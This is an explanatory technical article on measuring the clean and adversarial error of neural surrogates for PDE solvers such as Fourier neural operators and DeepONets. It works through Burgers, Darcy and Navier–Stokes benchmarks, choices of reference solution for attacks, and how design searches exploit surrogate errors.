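# Testing neural surrogates for scientific simulation on clean and adversarial inputs: which measurements reveal hidden fragility

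## Neural surrogates and how they are usually tested

A neural surrogate is a neural network that stands in for a scientific simulation. Scientists train it on examples of a simulation program's inputs and outputs, then use it to predict the output for new inputs in a small fraction of the time the program would take. Most of these simulations solve partial differential equations, which relate the rates at which a quantity changes in space and time. The heat equation, for instance, relates how fast a point warms or cools to the difference between its temperature and that of its surroundings. Partial differential equations also describe air flowing over a wing and water seeping through rock, and few of them have solutions that can be written as a formula.

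A numerical solver instead approximates the solution by replacing continuous space with a grid of points and continuous time with a series of short steps. This turns the equation into a very large amount of arithmetic. The solver is a function G that takes an input x, such as the initial state of a fluid, and returns a solution G(x). The surrogate F takes the same input and returns a prediction F(x).

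A finer grid makes a simulation more accurate but slower, which matters most when a task needs the same simulation many times. In *Fourier Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations*, Li, Kovachki and colleagues (2020) needed 30,000 runs to infer the starting state of a flow from sparse, noisy measurements of its later state. Their solver took 2.2 seconds per run, even with the largest time step that kept it stable, for a total of more than 18 hours. Their surrogate took 0.005 seconds per run and finished in two and a half minutes. Generating the training data and training the network took another 12 hours, so the surrogate saves only a modest amount of time on the first problem of this kind, but the saving grows with each further problem because the network doesn't need retraining.

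Weather centres now use such networks every day. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) into operation beside its physics-based model on 25 February 2025, and reports that AIFS uses about 1,000 times less energy to make a forecast (ECMWF, 2025). On 1 July 2025 it added a version that produces 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible outcomes (ECMWF, 2025). It upgraded both versions on 12 May 2026, and its *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), dated 4 December, announced experimental forecasts up to six weeks ahead. In the United States, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration launched its own suite on 17 December 2025. One of its models uses up to 99.7% less computing than its traditional counterpart, according to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026), and another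 combines AI with physics-based forecasting.

These weather models are surrogates in a looser sense. ECMWF trained AIFS on reanalyses, which are reconstructions of past weather that merge observations with a physics-based model. With a surrogate of a numerical solver, a tester can change the input, run the solver again and measure the prediction's error. The weather models don't allow this because no program exists that would return the exact training target for an input the tester chose.

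### How the networks compute a solution

A neural operator is a surrogate that maps an input function to a solution function, such as the field at the start of a simulation to the field at a later time. Two designs appear throughout the literature.

The Fourier neural operator, which Li and colleagues introduced, works on the input as a sum of waves. A small network first expands the value at each grid point into a longer list of numbers, called channels. Then come several Fourier layers, four in the original design. Each layer takes the Fourier transform of the channels, which splits them into waves of different frequency, discards all but the lowest frequencies, multiplies what remains by learned weights R and transforms the result back to the grid. Alongside this, a learned matrix W acts on each grid point separately. The layer adds the two results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear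 function σ:

v_next = σ( W v + inverse Fourier transform of [ R · Fourier transform of v ] )

A final small network turns the channels into the predicted field. Because every wave extends over the whole domain, a single layer lets each point of the output depend on every point of the input. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Neural Operators for Parametric PDEs* (2025), a review, stresses this advantage over ordinary convolutional networks. The layers discard high frequencies, but the nonlinear steps restore some of the lost detail. In one of Li and colleagues' fluid problems, cutting the true solution off at 20 frequencies leaves an error of about 2%, while their network reached 1% or less with only 12 frequencies per dimension in its layers.

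DeepONet, short for deep operator network, splits the work between two networks. *DeepONet* (2019), the paper that introduced the design, calls them the branch net and the trunk net. The branch network receives the input function x, sampled at a fixed set of points, and outputs N numbers b₁(x), …, b_N(x). The trunk network receives a location y and outputs N numbers t₁(y), …, t_N(y). The prediction at that location is

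F(x)(y) = b₁(x) t₁(y) + b₂(x) t₂(y) + … + b_N(x) t_N(y)

*A Mathematical Guide to Operator Learning* (2023) interprets the trunk as a learned set of basis functions and the branch as the network that computes their coefficients. Every prediction is therefore a weighted sum of the same N basis functions, and the input function can change only the coefficients. Heinlein and Taraz (2026), in *The Error of Deep Operator Networks Is the Sum of Its Parts*, measured how much each network contributes to the total error. They found that once N is large enough, most of the error comes from the branch's mapping from input function to coefficients.

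Unlike a neural operator, a physics-informed neural network learns the solution for only one starting state or material. It takes a location and a time as input and outputs the solution there. Training penalises the residual, which is the amount by which the predicted field fails to satisfy the governing equation, along with any mismatch at the boundaries and the start. The network can be trained without solver data, but it must be retrained for each new starting state or material. In this basic form, it also has no input function for a tester to change. *Physics-Informed Neural Operator for Learning Partial Differential Equations* (2021) describes a hybrid, a neural operator trained on solver data, the residual, or both.

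### Three standard test problems

Much of the research on neural operators uses three problems from the paper by Li and colleagues. In *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators*, Sun (2025) calls these problems canonical and attacks surrogates on all three.

Burgers' equation describes a simple fluid moving along a line:

∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x = ν ∂²u/∂x²

Here x is the position along the line and u is the velocity. The term u ∂u/∂x makes fast fluid catch up with slower fluid ahead of it, which steepens the velocity profile. The viscosity ν smooths the profile, so a smaller ν produces sharper fronts. The surrogate receives the velocity profile at time 0 and predicts the profile at time 1.

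Darcy flow describes a fluid seeping through a porous material that has settled into a steady state, so time plays no part:

−∇·( a ∇u ) = f, with u = 0 on the boundary

The coefficient a gives the permeability at each point of a square, u is the pressure, and f is a fixed source. The surrogate receives the map of a and predicts the map of u. In the benchmark, a takes only two values, 12 and 3, in random patches. Although the equation is linear in u, the relationship the surrogate must learn between a and u is nonlinear, since doubling a everywhere halves the pressure.

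The Navier–Stokes equations govern ordinary viscous fluids. The benchmark uses a two-dimensional version, written for the vorticity ω, which measures how fast the fluid spins at each point:

∂ω/∂t + v·∇ω = ν ∆ω + g, with ∇·v = 0

The velocity v carries the vorticity along, viscosity spreads it out, and g is a fixed stirring force. The condition ∇·v = 0 means the fluid does not compress. Li and colleagues had the network predict later vorticity from the vorticity over the first ten units of time. This is the hardest of the three problems. As the viscosity ν falls, the flow becomes chaotic, so they shortened the forecast from a final time of 50 at ν = 0.001 to 20 at ν = 0.00001.

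Two papers can report errors on the same named problem but have tested rather different tasks. For Burgers' equation, Li and colleagues set the viscosity ν to 0.1, whereas Sun used 0.01 and 0.001 and generated the starting profiles differently. At 0.001, Sun left DeepONet out of the comparison because it was difficult to train to sufficient accuracy.

### Measuring error on held-out inputs

To build a data set, researchers draw many random inputs, run the solver on each and store the input-output pairs. They then divide the pairs into training, validation and test sets. They use the training set to adjust the network's weights and the validation set to choose settings, such as the size of the network or when to stop training. They hold back the test set until both steps are finished. Li and colleagues mostly used 1,000 training cases and 200 test cases.

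Training usually minimises the mean squared error: take the difference between prediction and solver output at each grid point, square it, and average. Papers tend to report the relative L2 error, which divides the size of the error field by the size of the solver's field:

relative L2 error = ‖F(x) − G(x)‖ / ‖G(x)‖

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squares over the grid. For example, on a grid with four points, the solver's values might be 1, 2, 2 and 4, and the surrogate's predictions 1.1, 1.9, 2.1 and 3.9.

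| | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 | Sum of squares | Root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver, G(x) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 25 | 5 |
| Surrogate, F(x) | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 3.9 | | |
| Difference | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.04 | 0.2 |

The mean squared error is 0.04 / 4 = 0.01, and the relative L2 error is 0.2 / 5 = 0.04, or 4%. If the solver's values were ten times smaller (0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4) and the differences stayed the same, the mean squared error would still be 0.01, but the relative L2 error would rise to 40%.

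The reported error also depends on how a paper combines the errors of many test inputs. One way is to compute the ratio for each input and average the ratios. Heinlein and Taraz instead put all the solutions into one large table and compute a single ratio from it. For the two inputs just described, the average of the ratios is 22%, while the single ratio is about 5.6%, because the input with the large field dominates the sum. A surrogate that does badly on weak fields therefore looks much better when measured by the single ratio.

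On their own test sets, the Fourier neural operators of Li and colleagues had relative errors of 1.4% to 1.6% on Burgers' equation and about 1% on Darcy flow. On Navier–Stokes, the best error was 0.9% at the highest viscosity and about 16% at the lowest, where the models had 1,000 training cases. At an intermediate viscosity (ν = 0.0001), increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 cases cut the best error from 16% to 8%.

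Each of these figures is a clean error, meaning the error on held-out inputs that nobody has altered. It is an estimate of one quantity, the average error over all the inputs that the same random recipe could produce:

average over x drawn from μ of ‖F(x) − G(x)‖ / ‖G(x)‖

where μ is the probability distribution behind the recipe. The estimate can be very precise. If the errors on single inputs scatter around their mean with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, 200 independent test cases fix the mean to within about 0.035 of a point (0.5 divided by the square root of 200). But the precision belongs to the average and to that recipe. For Burgers' equation the recipe of Li and colleagues produces smooth random curves in which high frequencies are weak, and a test set made in this way hardly ever contains a jagged one. The figure is also a distance from the solver's output, and the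 solver has an error of its own against the exact solution.

### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial example is an input that has been slightly and deliberately altered to make a network's output badly wrong. The idea came from image classifiers, where a change to the pixels that is too small to affect the correct label can still change the predicted one. A surrogate outputs a field of numbers instead of a label, so the damage is measured by the size of the error.

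Let δ be the change, so that the altered input is x + δ. The perturbation budget is the set of changes that the test allows. Often it includes every change up to a maximum size, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where the tester picks ε. Other budgets suit other inputs. In Darcy flow, where the coefficient takes only two values, Sun limited how many grid points could switch between them. An attack is a search within the budget for the change that makes a chosen error largest, and some searches are much more thorough than others.

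Attacks also differ in what the attacker can see. With white-box access, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change at each input point would affect the error. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Attacks on surrogates are more complicated because the solver's output also changes when the input is altered. Some solvers allow their gradients to be computed, but many do not, and Sun treats these gradients as information beyond ordinary white-box access.

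The attacked error compares the surrogate's prediction, F(x + δ), with the solver's output for the same altered input, G(x + δ). Some studies compare the prediction with a different solution. Using the first comparison, Sun attacked a single Navier–Stokes input and raised the loss between surrogate and solver from 34.82 to 263.9, a factor of about 7.6.

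## Why a small average error does not limit the worst error

Clean error and attacked error both summarize the same function, which Sun calls the error operator, E(x) = F(x) − G(x). Sun separates the size of E at a fixed input from the rate at which E grows when the input changes. Clean error estimates the average relative size of E over the test distribution, while an attack searches for the largest size within the perturbation budget.

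The average does limit how common large errors can be. By Markov's inequality, the share of inputs with an error above some level t is at most the average divided by t. If the average error on clean inputs is 0.5%, at most 1% of inputs drawn from the same random distribution can have errors above 50%. But the inequality doesn't limit how large those errors are. It also doesn't apply to inputs from outside that distribution, and perturbed inputs often fall outside it.

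### A fault in one direction

Suppose that a surrogate matches its solver perfectly apart from one extra response. The inputs and outputs are fields on a 32 × 32 grid, so each is a list of 1,024 numbers, and both have a size of about 1. Let d be an input pattern of size 1, let w be an output pattern of size 1, and let

F(x) = G(x) + 5 (d·x) w

The product d·x measures how much of the pattern d the input contains. The surrogate wrongly adds 5 times this amount to its output.

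Suppose the test inputs contain hardly any of the pattern, so that d·x varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.001. The root-mean-square error is then 5 × 0.001 = 0.005, or 0.5%, and the average error is about 0.4%. If a tester adds 0.1 of the pattern to an input, the error rises to about 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, or 50%.

A random perturbation of the same size, 0.1, causes a much smaller error. It is spread over 1,024 independent directions, and the squares of its components must add up to 0.1², so its typical component along d is 0.1/√1,024, or about 0.003. The resulting error is about 1.6%.

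| Test | Amount of the pattern d | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Typical held-out input | 0.001 | 0.5% |
| Worst of 200 held-out inputs | about 0.003 | about 1.5% |
| Worst of a million held-out inputs | about 0.005 | about 2.5% |
| Random perturbation of size 0.1 | about 0.003 | about 1.6% |
| Perturbation of size 0.1 along d | 0.1 | 50% |

The figures for the worst held-out inputs assume that d·x follows a normal distribution. Under that assumption, a held-out input with an error of 50% would lie 100 standard deviations from the mean, so no realistic amount of extra test data would contain one. Repeating the random perturbation doesn't help much either, because each draw has only about a one in ten billion chance of producing an error of 10% or more. A careful tester might notice that noise raises the error from 0.5% to 1.6%, but could easily take this for the ordinary effect of noisier inputs.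 On a finer grid of 64 × 64 points, the random perturbation would produce an error of only 0.8%.

The fault adds only 0.005², or 0.000025, to the squared error of a typical example, so training is unlikely to remove it. Real data sets also contain neglected directions, such as the high-frequency patterns in the Burgers' benchmark.

However, the fault is easy to find with derivatives, because the derivative of E along d is 5 at every input, including ordinary test inputs. Some of the diagnostics that need less compute measure such derivatives.

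Trained surrogates show a similar gap. Zhang and Li (2022), in *Robust DNN Surrogate Models with Uncertainty Quantification via Adversarial Training*, trained a convolutional network to predict how a clamped plate bends under a load, given a 64 × 64 map of the plate's stiffness. They shifted each test input along the gradient of the network's loss and ran the solver again on the result. The mean squared error rose from 112 to 1,806, so the typical error grew about fourfold. Random perturbations of the same size did not reveal the problem.

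### Guaranteeing accuracy on every input

The uniform error is the largest error over a region of inputs. In *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) worked out how many training samples a learning method needs to guarantee a small uniform error.

In this setting, the learner reconstructs an unknown function on a d-dimensional cube from its exact values at m points. It can use any algorithm, has unlimited computing power, and can choose each point after seeing the values at earlier ones. Beforehand, it knows only that the function can be represented exactly by a ReLU network with L layers, at most 3d units in each layer, and weights no larger than c. The nonlinear step in a ReLU network replaces negative numbers with zero.

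Berner and colleagues proved that guaranteeing an error of at most ε everywhere takes a number of samples that grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^d. For ε = 1/1,024, the bound is

m ≥ 2^d · c^(dL) · (3d)^(d(L−2))

With 15 inputs, 7 layers and c = 2, this comes to about 10^160 samples, far more than the estimated number of atoms in the universe. If only the root mean square error has to be small, the number of samples needed grows no faster than a polynomial in d.

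The proof relies on gaps between the samples. Cutting every side of a 15-dimensional cube in half produces 2^15 = 32,768 cells. If the learner has 1,000 samples, at least 31,768 cells contain none of them. A ReLU network can be zero everywhere except for a bump inside one of these empty cells. Every sample then has the value zero, so the learner can't distinguish this network from the zero function, and whatever it predicts will be wrong by at least half the bump's height in one of the two cases. Yet a bump of height 1 that fits inside one cell has a root mean square of at most 1/√32,768, or about 0.55%, over the whole cube. (The limit on the weights restricts how tall a narrow bump can be, and the exact bound takes this into account.)

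Berner and colleagues also showed the effect in an ordinary trained network. They fitted a rapidly oscillating function of one variable using 1,000 samples. The average error was 0.0028, but the largest was 0.19, nearly 70 times as large.

These results belong to research on the "theory-to-practice gap", the difference between how few weights a network needs to represent a function and how many samples a learner needs to find that network. *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning via Sampling Complexity bounds* (2021) established the gap for uniform error, although only as a statement about rates and without concrete sample sizes. Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025), in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, extended it to DeepONets and to a family of neural operators that includes the Fourier neural operator. They measured error by

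(average of |error|^p)^(1/p)

The plain average is the case p = 1 and the root mean square is p = 2, while larger values of p give more weight to the largest errors. Grohs and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee that the error shrinks faster than N^(−1/p), where N is the number of training examples. At that rate, halving the error takes 4 times as much data for p = 2 and 1,024 times as much for p = 10. For the uniform error, no method can guarantee a rate of N^(−β) for any positive β, however small.

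Their theorems assume noise-free training data and inputs that vary in an unlimited number of independent directions. They also cover a very broad class of operators, consisting of every operator that the architecture can approximate at a given rate as the number of weights grows. For any learning method, at least one operator in that class is hard to learn, but the solution operator for Darcy flow or Burgers' equation may not be one of the hard ones. Berner and colleagues left open whether poor performance is typical, and noted that a method designed around extra knowledge of the target function might avoid their bound. Much of this kind of knowledge is available for solvers. For example, diffusion smooths out fine detail in the input.

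The theorems rule out a general guarantee, but they don't predict the worst error of any particular trained surrogate. The bumps they rely on are also harder to find than the fault in the worked example. A bump has no slope outside its own cell, so a gradient-based attack that starts elsewhere gets no information about where the bump is. Experiments are needed to measure how often trained surrogates contain either kind of fault.

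### Optimisation as an unintended attack

In some settings, someone could attack a simulation. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (2026) considers surrogates that receive live sensor readings from industrial equipment, and an intruder could falsify those readings. Most surrogates, though, run inside an organisation's own software, where it is more likely that the users' own search programs will find the errors by accident.

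Engineers often use a surrogate to search for the best design, such as the wing shape with the least drag. Scientists use one to solve inverse problems, in which they infer an input from measurements, such as rock permeability from observed pressures. In both cases, a program tries many inputs and keeps those with the best predicted results, but it can't distinguish a real improvement from a prediction error that looks like one.

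Suppose a designer uses the faulty surrogate from the worked example to increase the output pattern w. The best real improvement has a slope of 1 and lies in a direction perpendicular to d, while the surrogate's false response along d has a slope of 5. A step of size 0.1 along the surrogate's gradient is therefore almost entirely along d. The surrogate predicts an improvement of 0.51, but the real improvement is only 0.02.

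Yang, Azizzadenesheli and Ren (2025), in *Deep Physics Prior for First Order Inverse Optimization*, explained the same problem for inverse problems. If u* is the target output, the true mismatch of a candidate input x is

‖G(x) − u*‖² = ‖F(x) − u*‖² − 2⟨F(x) − u*, E(x)⟩ + ‖E(x)‖²

where the angle brackets stand for an inner product. The search makes F(x) − u* as small as possible. If it succeeds completely, the first two terms disappear and the true mismatch equals ‖E(x)‖², the squared error of the surrogate at the input that the search chose. *A newcomer's guide to deep learning for inverse design in nano-photonics* (2023) points out how closely gradient-based design resembles the fast gradient sign method, a standard attack on neural networks.

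Yang and colleagues tested this on Darcy flow. They trained a Fourier neural operator on 6,000 examples, then tried to recover the permeability map behind each of 100 pressure fields. The table gives the relative error between the recovered map's pressure field and the target pressure field.

| Search method | Continuous permeability | Two-valued permeability |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from a random start | 87.6% | 5.2% |
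| Gradient descent from a generative model's guess | 13.4% | 1.3% |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random sampling method | 3.8% | 1.1% |
| Gradient descent restricted to a generative model's outputs | 2.3% | 1.1% |

With continuous permeability, unrestricted gradient descent produced maps that were almost useless, and the largest error in the pressure reached 757. The other methods did far better with a surrogate of the same kind. The effect was much weaker when the permeability took only two values. Yang and colleagues didn't report the surrogate's clean error, so their results show how much the choice of search method matters but not how far the error rose above that baseline.

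In aerodynamic design, *ShapeBench* (Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) compared NeuralFoil, a neural network that predicts the forces on a wing's cross-section, with the solver XFOIL. NeuralFoil's average error in drag is 0.37% in ordinary flow and 2.0% after the wing stalls. When Fazliani and colleagues searched for the shape with the highest ratio of lift to drag, the surrogate and the solver differed by about 9% on the best design and by up to 18% on some designs along the way. Part of this increase comes from dividing one imperfect prediction by another, which can amplify the errors. Fazliani and colleagues also attributed it to the search's tendency to end up at the edge of the region where NeuralFoil is reliable. When the search instead sought low drag across several flight conditions, the error on the best designs was at most 2.67%.

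They also searched for car shapes with low drag. Every search method found a shape with very low predicted drag, but the cars had visibly unrealistic, drooping rear ends. No solver was available to check the predictions for these shapes.

Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control*, encountered the problem when using NeuralFoil to design gliders. Without a constraint on confidence, their search moved to wing shapes for which NeuralFoil's predictions are unreliable. To prevent this, they required the confidence score that NeuralFoil outputs with each prediction to stay high in all the conditions a glider would meet on its flight path. Song, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HFORD*, who design components for microchips, call the general problem an "optimization illusion", in which the surrogate predicts that a design meets its target almost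 exactly but the full simulation shows that it misses by a wide margin.

A gap between prediction and simulation can have causes other than the search. In *Flow-Corrected Shape Optimization* (2026), car shapes with a predicted drag reduction of 30% achieved only 14% to 21% in a full simulation, depending on the method. The surrogate predicted only the drag due to pressure, while the simulation also included friction, so some shortfall was likely even if the surrogate had predicted pressure drag perfectly.

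Some design searches that use a surrogate work well. *Inductively Scalable, Single-Step Neural Surrogates for Wave-Scattering Inverse Problems* (2026) compares lenses designed with a surrogate to lenses designed with the solver, and checks both with the solver. For one lens, the surrogate's design focused the wave to an intensity of 1,669, compared with 1,839 for the solver's design. For a larger lens with 13 focal points, the surrogate's design was slightly better, at 1,221 compared with 1,147.

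Whether a search succeeds depends partly on the surrogate's derivatives. *Derivative-Informed Fourier Neural Operator* (2025) shows that a surrogate with small output errors can often predict the objective accurately, but a gradient-based search also needs accurate derivatives to stop in the right place, because it stops where the slope is zero. *Bi-fidelity Design of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems Under Uncertainty Using Neural Networks* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for designs that must work under uncertain conditions. *Neural Operator Surrogates for Landweber Iteration in Solving Inverse Problems* (2026) bases its analysis of one method of solving inverse problems on the largest errors in the output and the derivative over a whole neighbourhood of the true solution, neither of which a held-out test measures. In *Neural operators for solving nonlinear inverse problems* (2025), the surrogate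 that predicted the solver's output more accurately didn't always recover the input more accurately.

### When the average is enough

For some uses, the clean error is the right measure. Suppose that an engineer knows how the stiffness of a material varies from one plate to the next and wants the average amount of bending. The engineer draws thousands of random stiffness maps, runs the surrogate on each and averages the results. If the maps come from the same distribution as the test set, the error in the final average can't exceed the average size of the individual errors:

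‖average of F(x) − average of G(x)‖ ≤ average of ‖F(x) − G(x)‖

A serious fault makes no practical difference here if the inputs almost never vary in the direction that exposes it, so a surrogate with low error on clean inputs and high error on adversarial ones may be adequate.

Zhang and Li's results support this. The network whose mean squared error rose from 112 to 1,806 under attack still estimated the average bending and average squared bending to within about 0.1% on ordinary test inputs. Random perturbations did not change these figures. Even on attacked inputs, the two estimates were off by only 0.4% and 0.7%, because errors on individual plates can partly cancel in an average.

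The argument depends on choosing the inputs independently of the surrogate's predictions. A design search violates this condition because each prediction influences which input the program tries next. Inputs can also drift from the test distribution without any search, for example when a factory changes its supplier.

Even with the right distribution, the clean error is a poor guide to rare events. Suppose the engineer instead wants the probability that a plate bends too far, which happens to one plate in 1,000. By Markov's inequality, a clean error of 0.5% still allows errors above 10% on up to one plate in 20. That is fifty times as many plates as actually bend too far, so the estimated probability could be badly wrong even though the average bending is accurate.

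## Which solution an attacked prediction should be compared with

Because altering the input usually changes the correct output too, a tester who attacks a surrogate has to decide which solution to compare the prediction F(x + δ) with. Sun distinguishes three quantities:

L1 = ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖

L2 = ‖F(x + δ) − G(x)‖

L3 = ‖F(x + δ) − G(x + δ)‖

L1 is the distance the prediction moves when the input changes. L2 compares the new prediction with the solver's solution for the original input. L3 compares it with the solver's solution for the altered input, so it is the attacked error. (These labels have nothing to do with the "L2" in "relative L2 error".)

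The solver G(x) = 2x illustrates the difference. Changing the input from 1 to 1.1 raises the correct output from 2 to 2.2.

| Surrogate | F(1) | F(1.1) | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect: F(x) = 2x | 2 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always answers 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Overreacts: F(x) = 3x − 1 | 2 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Constant offset: F(x) = 2x + 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

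Only L3 gives the perfect surrogate a score of zero. L1 and L2 give their best score to the surrogate that always outputs 2, so a tester using either to choose a model would pick one that ignores its input. L1 also fails to detect the constant offset, because it doesn't use the solver's output.

The triangle inequality limits how far apart the three can be:

|L1 − L2| ≤ ‖F(x) − G(x)‖

|L2 − L3| ≤ ‖G(x + δ) − G(x)‖

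L1 and L2 are almost equal when the surrogate is accurate on the original input, and L2 and L3 are almost equal when the solver's output hardly changes.

For image classifiers, the choice rarely matters because the small changes in an attack leave the correct label the same. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) describes the same three comparisons for classifiers and notes that they all agree if the classifier is right about the original input and small changes never alter the true label. Without those conditions the results can differ greatly, as the paper shows for simple yes-or-no rules applied to strings of bits. It recommends comparing the prediction with the true label of the altered input. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that this label is usually unavailable. For a surrogate, the solver can compute the correct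 solution for the altered input.

### What each attack finds

The choice of reference solution affects both the quantity the search tries to maximise and the quantity the tester reports at the end. Sun always reported L3 but varied what the search maximised.

All the surrogates compared were Fourier neural operators, and every search used gradients. On Burgers' equation, with a viscosity of 0.001, Sun attacked 50 inputs for 100 steps each. On Darcy flow, Sun attacked 20 inputs for 100 steps, and the budget limited how many of the roughly 7,000 grid points could switch between the two permeability values. On Navier–Stokes, Sun attacked 20 inputs for 50 steps and measured the error in the last predicted frame. The table gives the mean L3 at the end of each search. The last column gives the number of inputs on which maximising L3 produced the largest error.

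| Problem | Budget | Maximising L1 | Maximising L2 | Maximising L3 | L3 search best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 0.125 | 0.103 | 0.102 | 0.131 | 50 of 50 |
| Burgers | 0.5 | 0.098 | 0.096 | 0.279 | 50 of 50 |
| Burgers | 1.0 | 0.099 | 0.091 | 0.726 | 50 of 50 |
| Darcy | 100 points | 0.025 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 14 of 20 |
| Darcy | 250 points | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.040 | 17 of 20 |
| Darcy | 437 points | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.050 | 17 of 20 |
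| Darcy | 875 points | 0.029 | 0.031 | 0.077 | 20 of 20 |
| Navier–Stokes | 8 | 65.0 | 59.6 | 126.8 | 20 of 20 |
| Navier–Stokes | 16 | 68.9 | 61.5 | 186.7 | 20 of 20 |
| Navier–Stokes | 32 | 118.6 | 69.5 | 276.8 | 20 of 20 |
| Navier–Stokes | 64 | 190.8 | 88.6 | 324.6 | 18 of 20 |

Each problem has its own scale, so the figures can be compared only within a problem. The Burgers figures are sums of squared errors over 1,024 grid points. At a budget of 1.0, maximising L3 instead of L1 makes this sum about seven times as large, so the error field is about 2.7 times as large.

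On the same 50 Burgers inputs, the surrogate's clean error was 0.105 on this scale. The searches that maximised L1 and L2 ended below that at every budget, so on average these attacks made the surrogate slightly more accurate. A tester who used only these searches would have wrongly concluded that the surrogate was robust. L2 can also rise simply because the correct solution has moved, so reporting it as the final score could make the surrogate look more fragile than it is.

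On Darcy flow, the choice of objective makes little difference when only 100 points can change, but a large difference when 875 can. On Navier–Stokes, maximising L1 works better than it does elsewhere, and at the largest budget it produces more than half the error that maximising L3 produces. This may be because, in a chaotic flow, input changes that move the solution a long way also take it into states that the surrogate predicts badly, but Sun didn't test this. Sun raised the loss of the single Navier–Stokes input mentioned earlier to 263.9 with a budget of 32. That is close to the mean final loss of 276.8 for that budget, so the input wasn't an extreme case.

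A linear approximation explains why the searches find such different inputs. For a small change δ, the surrogate's output changes by about Aδ and the solver's by about Bδ, where A and B are the Jacobians of F and G at the original input. If e = F(x) − G(x) is the error field before the attack, then

L1 ≈ ‖Aδ‖

L2 ≈ ‖e + Aδ‖

L3 ≈ ‖e + (A − B)δ‖

Maximising L1 or L2 favours changes that strongly affect the surrogate's output. Many of these changes also strongly affect the solver's output, and a well-trained surrogate has learned to reproduce that effect. In L3 the shared response cancels, so maximising it favours changes to which the surrogate and solver respond differently. On Burgers and Navier–Stokes, Sun found that the changes from the L3 search contained visibly finer detail than those from the other searches.

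L1 also has the drawback that both L1² and its gradient are zero at δ = 0, so the search stays at the original input unless it starts from a small nonzero δ.

### Using the solver's output without its gradient

To follow the gradient of L3, a search needs the solver's derivatives as well as its output. Since many solvers don't provide derivatives, Sun also tested a "stop-gradient" version. It runs the solver on the altered input at every step, but treats the result as a constant when working out how to change the input next. For the squared error ½L3², the two gradients are

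full: (A − B)ᵀ (F − G)

stop-gradient: Aᵀ (F − G)

with everything evaluated at the current altered input. The superscript T marks the transpose of a matrix.

Leaving out B can send the search in the wrong direction. Suppose that G(x) = 2x again but F(x) = 1.9x. At x = 1, the surrogate predicts 1.9, which is 0.1 too low. The error is 0.1x, so increasing x makes it larger. But if the search holds the solver's output fixed at 2, lowering the prediction seems to widen the gap, so the search reduces x. At x = 0.9, the surrogate predicts 1.71, the solver returns 1.8, and the error has fallen to 0.09. Maximising L2 leads to the same mistake.

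Something similar may have happened on Burgers' equation, where the surrogate responded slightly less strongly than the solver in Sun's sensitivity measurements. The next table gives the mean squared error after each attack as a percentage of the clean value, for Burgers at a budget of 1.0 and for Darcy flow with 437 switched points. The Darcy figures come from a separate set of runs.

| Search | Burgers | Darcy |
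|---|---|---|
| Maximising L1 | 94% | 134% |
| Maximising L2 | 87% | 108% |
| Maximising L3, stop-gradient | 83% | 87% |
| Maximising L3, full gradient | 693% | 1,181% |

The stop-gradient search was the weakest of the four on both problems, although it ran the solver at every step. On these problems, running the solver helped only when the search also used the solver's derivatives.

Even searching with the full gradient doesn't guarantee finding the worst input. In Sun's Navier–Stokes test, the network receives ten frames of the flow, nine of which the solver computes from the starting state. The solver's derivatives therefore affect the search through the network's input as well as through the reference solution. At a budget of 64, a search that ignored the derivatives through frames 1 to 5 reached a mean L3 of 329.9, compared with 324.6 for the full gradient. Among the seven searches compared,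 the full gradient found the largest error on only 3 of the 20 inputs. A tester can safely run several searches and keep the input with the highest L3, because L3 measures the network's actual disagreement with the solver, whichever search found the input.

### The first study of attacks on neural operators

Adesoji and Chen (2022) presented *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness for Fourier Neural Operators* as a workshop poster and described it as the first work on this subject. They attacked Fourier neural operators on Burgers' equation, Darcy flow and Navier–Stokes. The attack could change each input value by at most ε, with ε between 0.01 and 5. Each search took ten gradient steps of size ε/10 and restarted ten times. They averaged the mean squared error over 100 test inputs.

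They intended to measure L3, but on two of the three problems they couldn't run the solver on the altered inputs. For Burgers and Darcy, the network worked on a coarse grid that kept only one in every eight points, while the solver needed the full grid. A change to the coarse input doesn't specify the values in between. They dealt with this by looking up a stand-in:

1. Generate a large collection of random full-resolution inputs, 5,000 for Burgers and 10,000 for Darcy.
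2. Reduce each one to the coarse grid.
3. Find the one closest to the altered input.
4. Run the solver on the full-resolution version of that neighbour and use the result as the reference.

The reference is therefore the correct solution to a slightly different problem. In the example with G(x) = 2x, if the collection contains only the inputs 1.0 and 1.3, the nearest neighbour of 1.1 is 1.0, so the reference is 2 and a perfect surrogate has an error of 0.2, as it does under L2. When the inputs are fields, the neighbour can be a poor match, because the collection consists of random fields generated in the usual way, whereas the attack pushes each grid point up or down separately. Adesoji and Chen acknowledged that an altered input could be very different from its closest neighbour, and that 10,000 fields might be too few for Darcy flow. Their procedure also retrains the network on the neighbours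 after perturbing the inputs, which makes the results harder to interpret.

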